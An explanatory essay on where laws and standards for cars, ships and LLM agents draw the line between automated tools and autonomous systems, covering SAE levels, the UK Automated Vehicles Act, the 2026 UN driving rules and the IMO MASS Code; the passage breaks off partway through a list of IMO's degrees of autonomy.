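# Where regulators draw the line between automated tools and autonomous agents

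## Automatic, automated, autonomous: the words and why the law needs a line

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy in machines usually means acting without human intervention, so nobody approves, changes or stops what the machine does while it is doing it. Laws and technical standards for cars, ships, weapons, aircraft, automated decisions and artificial intelligence (AI) use one or both words, and the wording can determine, among other things, who pays for a crash and whether a product may be sold. Legislators and standards bodies have never agreed on a common definition, and some decline to distinguish between the two words.

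The problem has become more pressing with LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, through other software, to reach a goal that someone gave it. Some of what these agents do resembles an ordinary script, and some resembles the work of an employee. The practical question is where to draw the legal line between automated tools and autonomous agents so that a regulator, a developer and a court would all classify the same system the same way. People often propose two criteria for LLM agents. One is open-endedness, roughly the lack of a fixed end point or range of tasks. The other is an unbounded action space, meaning that nobody can list in advance everything the system might do.

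### A thermostat, a lift and a robot vacuum cleaner

Even definitions of automation include the idea of independence. The chapter *Automation* (2003) in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard defines automation as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function formerly carried out by a human. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), by the American defence analysts Scharre and Horowitz, defines autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. These definitions are nearly the same, so anyone who wants to keep the words apart needs a further criterion, usually complexity.

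On that usage, a mechanical thermostat is automatic. A strip of metal bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, describes automatic systems in general as reacting to a simple threshold value. Automated systems instead follow rules that people have worked out in detail beforehand. A modern lift, for example, collects calls from several floors, stops at them in an order that a program determines, reopens its doors when something blocks them and stays put when too many people get in. A lift also fits the FAA's definition exactly, since it does without the attendant who used to work the controls, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous.

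Bächle reserves "autonomous" for systems that can draw patterns from unfamiliar data and adapt to situations nobody planned for step by step. This is hard to apply to a robot vacuum cleaner, because its owner may not be able to tell from watching it whether it is automated or autonomous. A basic model can cross an unfamiliar room, get round a chair that has been moved and return to its charger by following a few rules (turn after hitting something, follow the wall, return when the battery is low), which makes it automated. A more expensive model that maps the flat and learns which rooms get dirty has at least some claim to being called autonomous.

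Scharre and Horowitz put a thermostat in each of their three classes: a mechanical one is automatic, a programmable one is automated, and one that learns the household's habits is an example of what some people would call autonomous. All three keep a room warm without supervision, so the label changes even though the task and the human's part in it stay the same. They also class self-driving cars as automated, like the programmable thermostat. They concede that the classes have no clear boundaries and that people may disagree about any given system, which makes the classes a poor basis for imposing a fine.

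### Autonomous in doing what?

They attribute the confusion to people using "autonomy" for several things. One is the machine's complexity, and another is its relationship with the person in charge of it. If the machine waits for human input before continuing, the human is "in the loop". If it continues by itself while a person monitors it and can step in, the human is "on the loop". If nobody can step in, the human is "out of the loop". These categories don't depend on the machine's complexity, so both a land mine and a toaster with its lever pushed down have the human out of the loop in the sense they use.

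The toaster and the mine also show why the function matters, because both work by very simple mechanical switches and act without waiting for approval, yet only the mine is built to kill people. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the task. A car that drives itself, for example, still leaves a person to choose the destination. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, goes further and rejects "full autonomy" as meaningless, because no machine performs every possible task and people still choose each machine's mission and set its limits.

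This seems right, and it means that anyone drafting a law about autonomous systems needs to specify which function is autonomous. A program that writes emails unaided but cannot send them is autonomous only in drafting. If a statute just refers to an "autonomous system", a court has to guess which function the legislature meant.

### Where the numbered levels come from

Many legal instruments grade autonomy instead of drawing a single line, a practice that goes back to engineers' work on undersea robots in the 1970s. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could do one-off jobs unaided. The engineers' compromise was supervisory control, in which a person plans the work, hands short stretches of it to a computer, watches, and takes back control when necessary. One manipulator arm under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt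 this way. The operator stored commands for the arm to grip, turn, and pull. If the pull met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on and the arm repeated the cycle. The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

A widely used ten-level scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In the version later writers usually give, the person does everything at level 1. The computer sets out the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, then informs the person always (level 7), on request (level 8) or only if it decides to (level 9). At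 level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale ranks systems by who decides and who is told about it, regardless of their complexity. The mechanical thermostat therefore ranks near the top, while a highly sophisticated program that recommends a treatment to a doctor is at level 4.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by dividing automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. A routing program for ships might gather and analyse weather forecasts without help, suggest a course, and leave the steering entirely to the crew. A single level for the whole program would hide what matters most to a maritime lawyer, that a person still steers the ship. Miller and Parasuraman later argued similarly that the scales work best when applied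 to each subtask separately, and that one level for a whole system is an average.

Sheridan was surprised and somewhat concerned that people had taken the published levels so seriously. In 2012, Scharre and Horowitz report, an advisory board to the US Department of Defense rejected the concept of levels altogether. Critics also object that a one-dimensional scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. Even so, the FAA's chapter lists levels of automation from high to low, the carmakers' standards body SAE has its own levels for driving, and several groups have recently proposed levels for LLM agents. Part of the appeal is presumably that a numbered level is easy to write into a rule.

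### How an LLM agent works

There is no agreed definition of "agent" either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the research literature and finds that researchers use the term for systems that merely call other software, systems that pursue an objective over many steps and systems that change their behaviour over time. AI companies differ too. OpenAI, as quoted in the paper, describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording would cover many ordinary programs, and arguably the lift, whereas Anthropic's depends on whether the model determines the steps.

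A tool is a function, program or interface that the model can call to read or change something outside itself. The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that provides the tools and runs the loop. One of the short test tasks in Lassiter and Bent's survey is to find Mike's email address and then write to him.

1. The user types the goal. The scaffold passes it to the model, together with a list of the available tools: say, a search of the user's contacts and a program that sends mail.
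2. The model produces a tool call, a piece of text that names the contacts search and gives "Mike" as the search term.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, an address, to the text that the model works from.
4. The model produces another tool call, this time for the mail program, with the address and a message. The scaffold sends the message and returns a confirmation.
5. The model produces a closing report to the user in place of a further call, and the loop ends.

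A programmer could write a short script for the same job, and if all went well nobody would notice the difference. But if the search returns two Mikes, the script will follow whatever rule its author wrote for that case, or fail if there isn't one. The model may search again with a surname, check old messages to see which Mike is more likely, ask the user, or pick one and send. Nobody wrote a rule for that choice, whereas the operator of the undersea arm had written every branch the arm could take.

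An agent may also take different steps each time it does the same task. Lassiter and Bent describe an agent that handles returns for an online shop. It can confirm that the item has arrived, restock it and refund the customer, but on some attempts it only pays the refund. A developer who has to declare in advance what such a system does can confidently describe its tools and goal, but not its exact sequence of actions.

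Counting those actions does not help much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent runs, follows one run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The study treats those two as the ones that matter, and a court hearing a complaint about the message would surely do the same.

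The human's role depends largely on the scaffold and its settings. The same model can wait for approval before every tool call, show its calls to a user who can stop it, or run unattended. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, switching off the approval step moves the email agent from level 5 to level 7 or higher without any change to the model. Users do not always understand which arrangement they are in. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

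In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Agents do less well where success depends on judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

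Legislators who want a numerical threshold may be tempted to use time horizons, which measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. METR says explicitly that this is not how long an agent can act autonomously. An agent with a horizon of many hours may need a person's approval at every step, and a thermostat, which has no meaningful time horizon, can run unattended for years.

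### What a legal definition is for

Vague words do more harm in law than in everyday speech because legal definitions have consequences. A definition can trigger duties, so that the maker of any product it covers has to test it, document it or warn its users. The European Union's definition of an "AI system" works largely in this way. A definition can also shift liability, for example from the person in the driving seat to the manufacturer. It can permit something, such as a ship sailing without a crew, or forbid something, such as a class of weapon. Or it can restrict how a product is marketed, so that a dealer cannot sell a car as self-driving if the driver has to keep watching the road.

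The same word can rightly have different definitions in different laws, partly because the consequences of a badly drawn definition vary. If a record-keeping duty covers too many machines, some lift manufacturers have to fill in an unnecessary form, whereas an equally broad ban would stop lifts from operating. Scharre and Horowitz apply similar reasoning to weapons. They argue that because people are mostly concerned about future systems, a definition that includes wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. That conclusion is open to challenge, because a legislature may well want to regulate something already in service. But the method is sound. Drafters have to test their wording against the machines it would cover and ask whether the legal consequence makes sense for each.

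Definitions also vary because people have a stake in the rules that depend on them. Scharre and Horowitz observed in 2015 that some people were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons before there was agreement on what counted as one, so arguments about the definition became entangled with arguments about the technology. Someone who opposes a rule can press for a narrow definition instead of opposing the rule openly. This also means that a definition copied from one statute into another may be too broad for its new purpose.

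### Design, capability and use

Legal tests of autonomy also differ in the facts an official has to establish. Under a design test, the official establishes what the maker designed the system to do and said it would do. Suppose a car can keep its lane and its distance from other cars, but its maker designed it for a driver who watches the road at all times, and wrote this in the manual. Under a design test, the car is still a driver's aid, even if the driver falls asleep and the car gets home safely.

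A capability test classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of its declared purpose. Under this test, a gun turret whose software can select a target and fire without approval counts as autonomous from the day it leaves the factory, even if its instructions require an operator to approve every shot.

The result of a use test depends on how people actually use and supervise the system. For example, a bank's software might recommend which loan applications to refuse, with an employee signing each refusal. A person is deciding if the employee reads the files and sometimes overrules the software, but the decision is effectively automated if the employee signs two hundred refusals an hour without opening a file.

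Each test has its own problem of proof. A design test relies on documents that exist before the product goes on sale, so a developer can know its legal position in advance. But a developer who controls the documents can also word them to avoid the rule. A capability test avoids this problem, but its result depends on the tester. METR chooses a suitable scaffold and adjusts it to remove spurious failures before it measures a model, and a less patient examiner might find the same model less capable. The evidence for a use test is in logs and working habits, most of which arise only after the sale, in places the developer may never see.

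These tests can classify the same email agent differently. Suppose its developer designs and sells it as an assistant that asks before sending any message, but includes a setting that lets it send without asking. One customer leaves the confirmation on but clicks "yes" every time without reading the draft. The agent is a supervised tool under a design test and autonomous under a capability test. Under a use test, it is autonomous when used by that customer but a supervised tool when used by a colleague who reads every draft.

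## Cars: the SAE levels and the laws built on them

The best-known scale of automation is the one for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016, sorts driving features into six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). SAE first issued the standard in 2014 and wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). That edition was still current in March 2026.

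Nobody has to use the standard, and SAE describes the levels as technical rather than legal. Regulators have built on them anyway.

### What counts as driving

SAE starts from the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to set off.

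SAE's term for watching the road and responding to it is "object and event detection and response." Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, told SAE International in a 2021 interview that this was the tough part, because engineers could automate steering and speed but not yet all of detection and response. Driverless taxis now do all of it within limited areas.

A system counts as driving automation only if it does some or all of the driving on a "sustained" basis, meaning it keeps working both between events on the road and through them. Automatic emergency braking does not count, however sophisticated it is, because it acts only for a moment. Ordinary cruise control does not count either, because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control counts because it adjusts its speed to keep its distance from that car.

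The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions its maker designed it for. Either a person takes over the driving, or the car has to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as on the hard shoulder with hazard lights flashing. SAE treats performing the fallback as a separate ability from driving. For example, a system may drive well in a traffic jam but be unable to get off a bridge that has no hard shoulder.

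Those conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), an idea that has since spread to ships. An ODD can specify types of road, weather, daylight, speed and area. One of SAE's examples is a lorry that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along set roads and only in daytime. The manufacturer chooses the ODD and may make it narrow for business or technical reasons.

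### From the answers to a level

To assign a level, SAE asks who does each part of the work while the feature is switched on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
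| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both. The main dividing line is at Level 3, where the system also takes over watching the road and responding to what happens. SAE calls everything from Level 3 upwards an "automated driving system" and everything at Levels 1 and 2 "driver support". At Level 4, the system must be able to perform the fallback whenever it is needed. A system that can pull over by itself in most situations but sometimes needs a person is still Level 3. SAE does not allow fractional levels, and Wendling said the "Level 2-Plus" that some suppliers advertise does not exist.

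Lane-keeping systems fall on both sides of the line between Level 0 and Level 1. A system that nudges the car back when it drifts over a marking is outside the scale, or in effect at Level 0. One that steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane is at Level 1, and adding adaptive cruise control brings the combination to Level 2.

A system such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can turn at junctions and stop at lights in a city, is also at Level 2, because the driver has to supervise it and deal with whatever it misses. Wendling put Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise at the same level. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they still have to watch the road because it cannot guarantee a warning when something goes wrong.

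With a Level 3 motorway system, the person in the driving seat can stop watching the road. If a car in a traffic jam reaches a crash scene that the system cannot handle, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. SAE compares that person to someone who notices a telephone ringing without having listened for it. The person must also react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even if the system gives no alert.

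A driverless taxi that works only in a mapped city centre is at Level 4. If a component fails, the taxi pulls over and calls for help, and the people inside are only passengers. Remote staff complicate the classification. Wendling gave the example of a taxi that can pass a double-parked vehicle only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The taxi is at Level 4 if it carries out instructions sent by an employee, but at Level 3 if the employee drives it past with a joystick, even though the manoeuvre looks the same from the street.

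SAE describes its levels as names for different divisions of work, not a ranking, although the numbers 0 to 5 suggest one. A higher level does not necessarily mean a more sophisticated system. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 on enclosed courses for decades, and SAE acknowledges that a Level 3 system for open roads and bad weather is much harder to build.

### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

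SAE advises against the term "autonomous" for several reasons. Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Other people then extended it from making decisions to everything a system does, so it came to mean the same as "automated". This usage hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles or a control centre. SAE would call a car that needs such help for important functions "cooperative".

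People also disagree about which cars count as "autonomous." Some apply the word only to Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above. In law, "autonomy" means self-government, which even the most advanced driving systems lack because they follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

This last reason would rule out every car on the road, so it is a good argument for engineers to drop the word but doesn't much help a court whose statute already contains it. SAE also rejects "self-driving", and it advises against "automated vehicle" because levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles. The same car may have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature, and its level at any moment depends on which one the driver has switched on.

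### A level records what the maker intended

SAE says that manufacturers assign the levels, and it considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would establish a feature's level. The level expresses the manufacturer's design intention, which the manufacturer is expected to explain to users in the owner's manual and elsewhere. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a design test.

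How well the person or the system performs therefore does not change the classification. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is driving is still officially the person on standby. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it encounters one road it cannot handle.

Even at Level 5, where the ODD is unlimited, classification depends partly on the maker's intention. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could, so it may pull over and wait during a white-out. SAE would let a maker claim Level 5 for a car that works on every road in the United States but not in Canada, provided that the reason is legal or commercial. If the software cannot cope with Canadian roads, the car is Level 4. An inspector could not tell the two levels apart by watching the car stop at the border.

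### Tesla and the Level 2 declaration

The level a manufacturer declares can determine whether it needs a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires permits for testing and deploying cars at Levels 3 to 5, but not for Level 2 features. Tesla told the department that its city-driving software was Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it, while selling the software to the public as "Full Self-Driving".

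The legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman object that classifying a system by its maker's word lets companies avoid the rules for testing automated vehicles. A company can declare its software Level 2 and have customers supervise it on public roads, while developing it in the hope that it will one day drive without supervision.

SAE's text gives the objection some support. A prototype intended for Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. If Tesla intends its software to drive unsupervised eventually, its customers look rather like test drivers. But Tesla can cite the same passage, because SAE refers to the intention for the *production* feature, and the product now on sale comes with an instruction to pay attention. The disagreement is about whether to classify the version in the car today or the one the company is working towards. J3016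 does not settle this, so a regulator and a developer could each apply it in good faith and get different levels.

Wendling said that companies that manipulate labels risk serious liability and that their competitors will expose them. Wendling was describing a company that promises Level 3 and delivers Level 2. The answer is less reassuring about the case that worries Widen and Koopman, in which a company declares too low a level. Such a company has told its customers to watch the road, which may well help it in court after a crash.

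SAE's better reply is that J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements. Wendling called it a convention that could have been different, and added that people could not have these arguments without it. This is fair, so a legislature that uses SAE levels as a threshold for permits has to provide its own way to check the level a manufacturer declares. It could treat that level as evidence and weigh it against engineering plans, test records and what executives tell investors.

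California has made more progress with the names. In 2022 the department accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive and gave Tesla time to correct it. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not face a suspension. The outcome did not change the Level 2 classification. The case against the names depended on that classification, because "Autopilot" misleads people only if they have to keep watching the road.

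Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class actions over those claims. The court saw no proof that all the customers had read the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling concerns who can sue together and does not decide what a Level 2 car is.

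### The road and the person in the seat

Critics also complain that the levels describe the machine and neglect both the road and the human. The complaint about the road is partly right, and SAE more or less concedes it. For simplicity, SAE used a single scale to cover two separate issues, the division of work between person and system and the conditions of driving. It therefore asks anyone describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 to state the ODD along with the level. But the ODD is easy to leave out when quoting a level, including in advertisements and statutes, and "Level 4" alone does not distinguish an airport shuttle from a taxi in city traffic.

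SAE can defend its treatment of the human by pointing out that each level assigns a role to the person in the car. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how later editions expanded to recognise human roles, and then fleet operations and remote assistance centres. Wendling also pointed out that other SAE committees deal with driver monitoring.

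However, J3016 assigns the roles that people are supposed to play. Early Tesla cars checked for a driver's attention by sensing hands on the steering wheel, and Wendling described how people defeated the check by hanging a weight on the wheel. Some users even left the driver's seat. Their cars were still Level 2, because the level depends on the role assigned to the driver, even when the driver doesn't perform it. An engineer has good reason to keep the definition stable in this way, but a regulator who wants to prevent crashes needs to know what drivers actually do, which the level does not show.

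### The UK's monitoring test

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". This puts the line roughly between SAE Levels 2 and 3. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* likewise concludes that "hands off, eyes on" driver assistance features should fail the test.

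Under this definition alone, a Level 2 car would be travelling "autonomously" if its driver fell asleep, because nobody would be monitoring it. The Act therefore adds a wider "self-driving test". Somebody must have designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. The sleeping driver's car does not meet the intention requirement, and very likely does not meet the capability requirement either.

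The Act thus combines a design test with a capability test, and defines the design goal by what people do. The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, assesses each vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, which gives the ODD legal force. The minister works from a statement of safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company must take responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The minister can suspend or withdraw authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes, so poor performance has a legal effect that it does not have under J3016.

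The Act also goes further than SAE on handovers. If a car can demand that the person in charge take over, the rules must aim to ensure that everyone who may lawfully sit there, including disabled people, can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond. The car must also deal safely with getting no response. At Level 3, SAE expects the person to perform the fallback and treats the car's ability to stop in its lane if they don't respond as an optional feature. A Level 3 system without that feature would be hard to get authorised in Britain.

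Courts could find it difficult to apply the Act to remote supervision. The Act does not require the monitoring individual to be in the vehicle, so an employee who watches a single taxi's cameras, ready to press a stop button, would seem to prevent it from travelling autonomously, while an employee who responds only when a taxi signals for help would not. If one employee watches ten taxis and can stop any of them, a judge would have to decide whether that person is monitoring with a view to *immediate* intervention.

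A British manufacturer can still avoid the authorisation scheme by designing its feature for a driver who watches the road. But the Act's marketing sections make it an offence to use restricted terms for unauthorised vehicles or to confuse drivers about whether a vehicle can drive itself. A manufacturer that chooses the lighter rules therefore can't market its feature as self-driving. California reached a similar result with Tesla.

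The Act's main provisions were still not in force a year after it passed, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles has taken effect.

### The UN rules of 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. The first, listed as UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), provides for official approval of vehicles and binds the members of its agreement except those that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet (United Nations treaty notice, 2026). The second, a global technical regulation, takes effect only through each country's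 own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Reports conflict about when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to be in force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185 better, since governments have six months to object.

Both news reports call the systems "fully autonomous", an example of the confusion SAE complains about. The official texts use "automated". The global technical regulation requires the maker to show that its system can safely perform the entire dynamic driving task, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Performing the entire task is the threshold for Level 3, so the rules can cover a motorway system that still needs a person on standby. China is preparing mandatory national standards on the same basis,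 with detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The UN rules differ from J3016 in what they require as proof. A manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It must also monitor its vehicles after sale. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is sensible, given SAE's view that no set of tests can establish a level, but it leaves more to judgment, so two approval authorities could disagree about the same safety case.

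The maker's declaration still determines which rules apply first. A company that claims its car can drive itself now has to prove it. Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* reports that the forum adopted a separate UN regulation in 2024 for features that assist a driver. A company that declares Level 2 therefore faces some UN requirements, but not those for automated driving, and it does not have to prove that the car was always meant to need a driver.

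## Ships: the IMO code for autonomous vessels

Shipping regulators still use the word "autonomous", which SAE advises carmakers to drop. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first global safety code for cargo ships that software or people ashore can operate. IMO (2026) calls these vessels "maritime autonomous surface ships" (MASS), and the code is called the MASS Code for short.

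Older shipping rules, including the main safety treaty, SOLAS, assume that every ship carries at least a minimum crew. An owner who hands some of the crew's work to software may be unable to comply with them, however safe the ship is. Under the Code, the owner can instead submit the design to the flag state (the country that registers the ship), which tests it, issues a MASS Safety Certificate and records any exemptions from SOLAS. The Code's definitions therefore serve mainly to permit autonomous vessels, subject to many conditions.

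### When a ship counts as a MASS

The Code defines a MASS twice. Its list of definitions describes "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". That would cover nearly every modern merchant ship, since an autopilot can hold a course for hours. The definition also fits badly with ships steered from shore, which the Code plainly covers even though they depend on constant human interaction.

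The chapter on application more usefully defines a MASS as a ship to which the Code applies. The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS with systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, but only where the flag state considers compliance with other rules "impracticable or insufficient".

The preamble adds that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS". A MASS differs from a conventional ship in having autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew on board would otherwise perform. Taken literally, that description also fits a ship with an autopilot, which replaces the helmsman by reading the compass, working out how far the ship is off course, picking a rudder angle and moving the rudder.

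An ordinary ship with an autopilot stays outside the Code because its flag state judges that complying with existing rules, which already deal with autopilots, is neither impracticable nor insufficient. Relying on the flag state's judgment works for a device everyone understands, but two flag states could easily disagree about a newer product, such as a system that proposes a turn and makes it unless the officer objects within thirty seconds.

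### Autonomy belongs to a function

The Code applies the word "autonomous" to "processes or equipment" rather than to ships. Such processes or equipment count as autonomous if they are designed and verified to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" in conditions specified beforehand.

"Control action" here covers acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action, the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated in 2000. An "agent" is a human or a piece of software responsible for performing or supervising control actions, so one program may supervise another.

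The definition of "control action" joins the four stages with "or", so on a literal reading a system is autonomous even if it determines only how to acquire and analyse information. A lookout system that chooses where to point its cameras and decides which radar echoes are ships would qualify, even if an officer made every decision about steering. Reserving "autonomous" for systems that determine what the ship does would be more natural, but the Code does not require it.

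The Code applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function separately, even when people on board handle all the others. It divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of these may be autonomous, and the requirements for each apply only if the owner plans to make it autonomous or remotely operated. Scharre and Horowitz recommended much the same approach, arguing that calling a machine autonomous means little until someone names the task.

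### Proof as part of the definition

Under the Code, a system must be "verified" to count as "autonomous", meaning that testing and evaluation have proved that it meets its technical requirements at a particular stage of development. A steering system designed to avoid collisions but never tested is therefore not "autonomous", even if it behaves exactly like a tested one at sea. SAE takes nearly the opposite approach by basing its levels for cars on the maker's intention.

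The proof starts with the Concept of Operations, which describes the ship, its systems and people's role in running it. The applicant also writes a test plan covering matters such as unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and its fail-safe modes. Simulation can form part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, surveys the ship before issuing the certificate. In the meantime, a provisional certificate can allow the ship to operate for a set period in a set area, provided its individual systems have passed their own tests.

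The proof can also go out of date. A major software update that may affect a system's stability or security requires another survey, and any change to the Concept of Operations requires repeating the affected part of the risk assessment.

All this lets a court ask for the test reports instead of guessing what the maker intended. But the requirement works because the Code offers owners something they want. An owner who skips the tests remains under the ordinary rules, which assume a crew. If a law instead imposed duties on autonomous systems, the same word would let a developer escape those duties by never testing the product.

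### The operational envelope

Chapter 8 of the Code sets operating limits for each system and for the ship as a whole. Each system has an operational design domain (ODD), a term also used for cars, which is the range of conditions in which the system can operate as intended. These conditions include internal events, such as the failure of a component, as well as weather and geography. The ship has an "operational envelope", which describes its capabilities and limitations. The envelope includes the ODDs of all the relevant systems, the area of operation, the traffic and radio coverage there, and the division of tasks between people and machines.

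Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its ODD. If it is not, but the ship can stay within its envelope by other means, the ship is in a "degraded state". If the ship cannot, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers defined beforehand, and notify the crew and any remote operators. If the fallback also fails, a contingency plan applies.

A car's fallback usually ends in a stop. Stopping may be a poor choice for a large ship in a busy strait, because the ship can drift into other traffic. The Code allows for several fallback states. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time. Each should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and the owner should be able to test the procedures for entering and leaving it.

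### A cargo ship that steers itself in open sea

Suppose a cargo ship has software that avoids collisions by itself in open sea, while engineers on board run the engines. The flag state's record for such a ship includes a table of functions for each phase of the voyage, showing who performs and who supervises each one, and where. A simplified version might look like this:

| Voyage phase | Function | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
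|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Avoiding collisions | Officer on the bridge | Master on board |
| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | Software on board | Officer on the bridge |
| Open sea | Running the engines | Engineers on board | Chief engineer on board |
| Approaching port | Avoiding collisions | Officer on the bridge | Master on board |

The software's ODD might set a minimum distance from land, a maximum wave height and a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. Suppose the software detects a tanker crossing from the right. It calculates that the ships will pass too close, decides to turn right and pass behind the tanker, moves the rudder, and returns to the planned route once the tanker is clear. The officer watches but does not intervene. During this maneuver, only the collision-avoidance function is autonomous in the Code's sense, not the engines.

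Under the Code, a collision-avoidance system should make timely decisions to alter course "and/or speed", but here the engineers control the speed. If the software can only send them a request to slow down, the engineers carry out that part of the manoeuvre. The owner then has to either include this in the allocation of tasks or narrow the ODD to waters where there is always room to turn.

If the main radar then fails, the software may be outside its ODD. The officer takes over and the ship continues on its spare radar in a degraded state. If fog also comes down and the ship can no longer continue within its envelope, it enters one of its fallback states, perhaps by slowing to the lowest speed at which it can still steer.

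The ship is labelled a "maritime autonomous surface ship" on its certificate, although it has a full crew and uses the software for only part of each voyage. If the owner later removed the crew and ran the engines from shore, the ship would look far more autonomous, but its collision-avoidance function would be no more autonomous than before. Someone ashore would now have to supervise that function.

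### The four degrees that the Code leaves out

Many descriptions of the Code sort ships into four degrees of autonomy. The degrees come from a review that IMO began in 2018 to find out how its existing treaties applied to autonomous ships. Baird Maritime's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee completes regulatory scoping exercise covering autonomous ships* lists them:

1. a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support
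2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board
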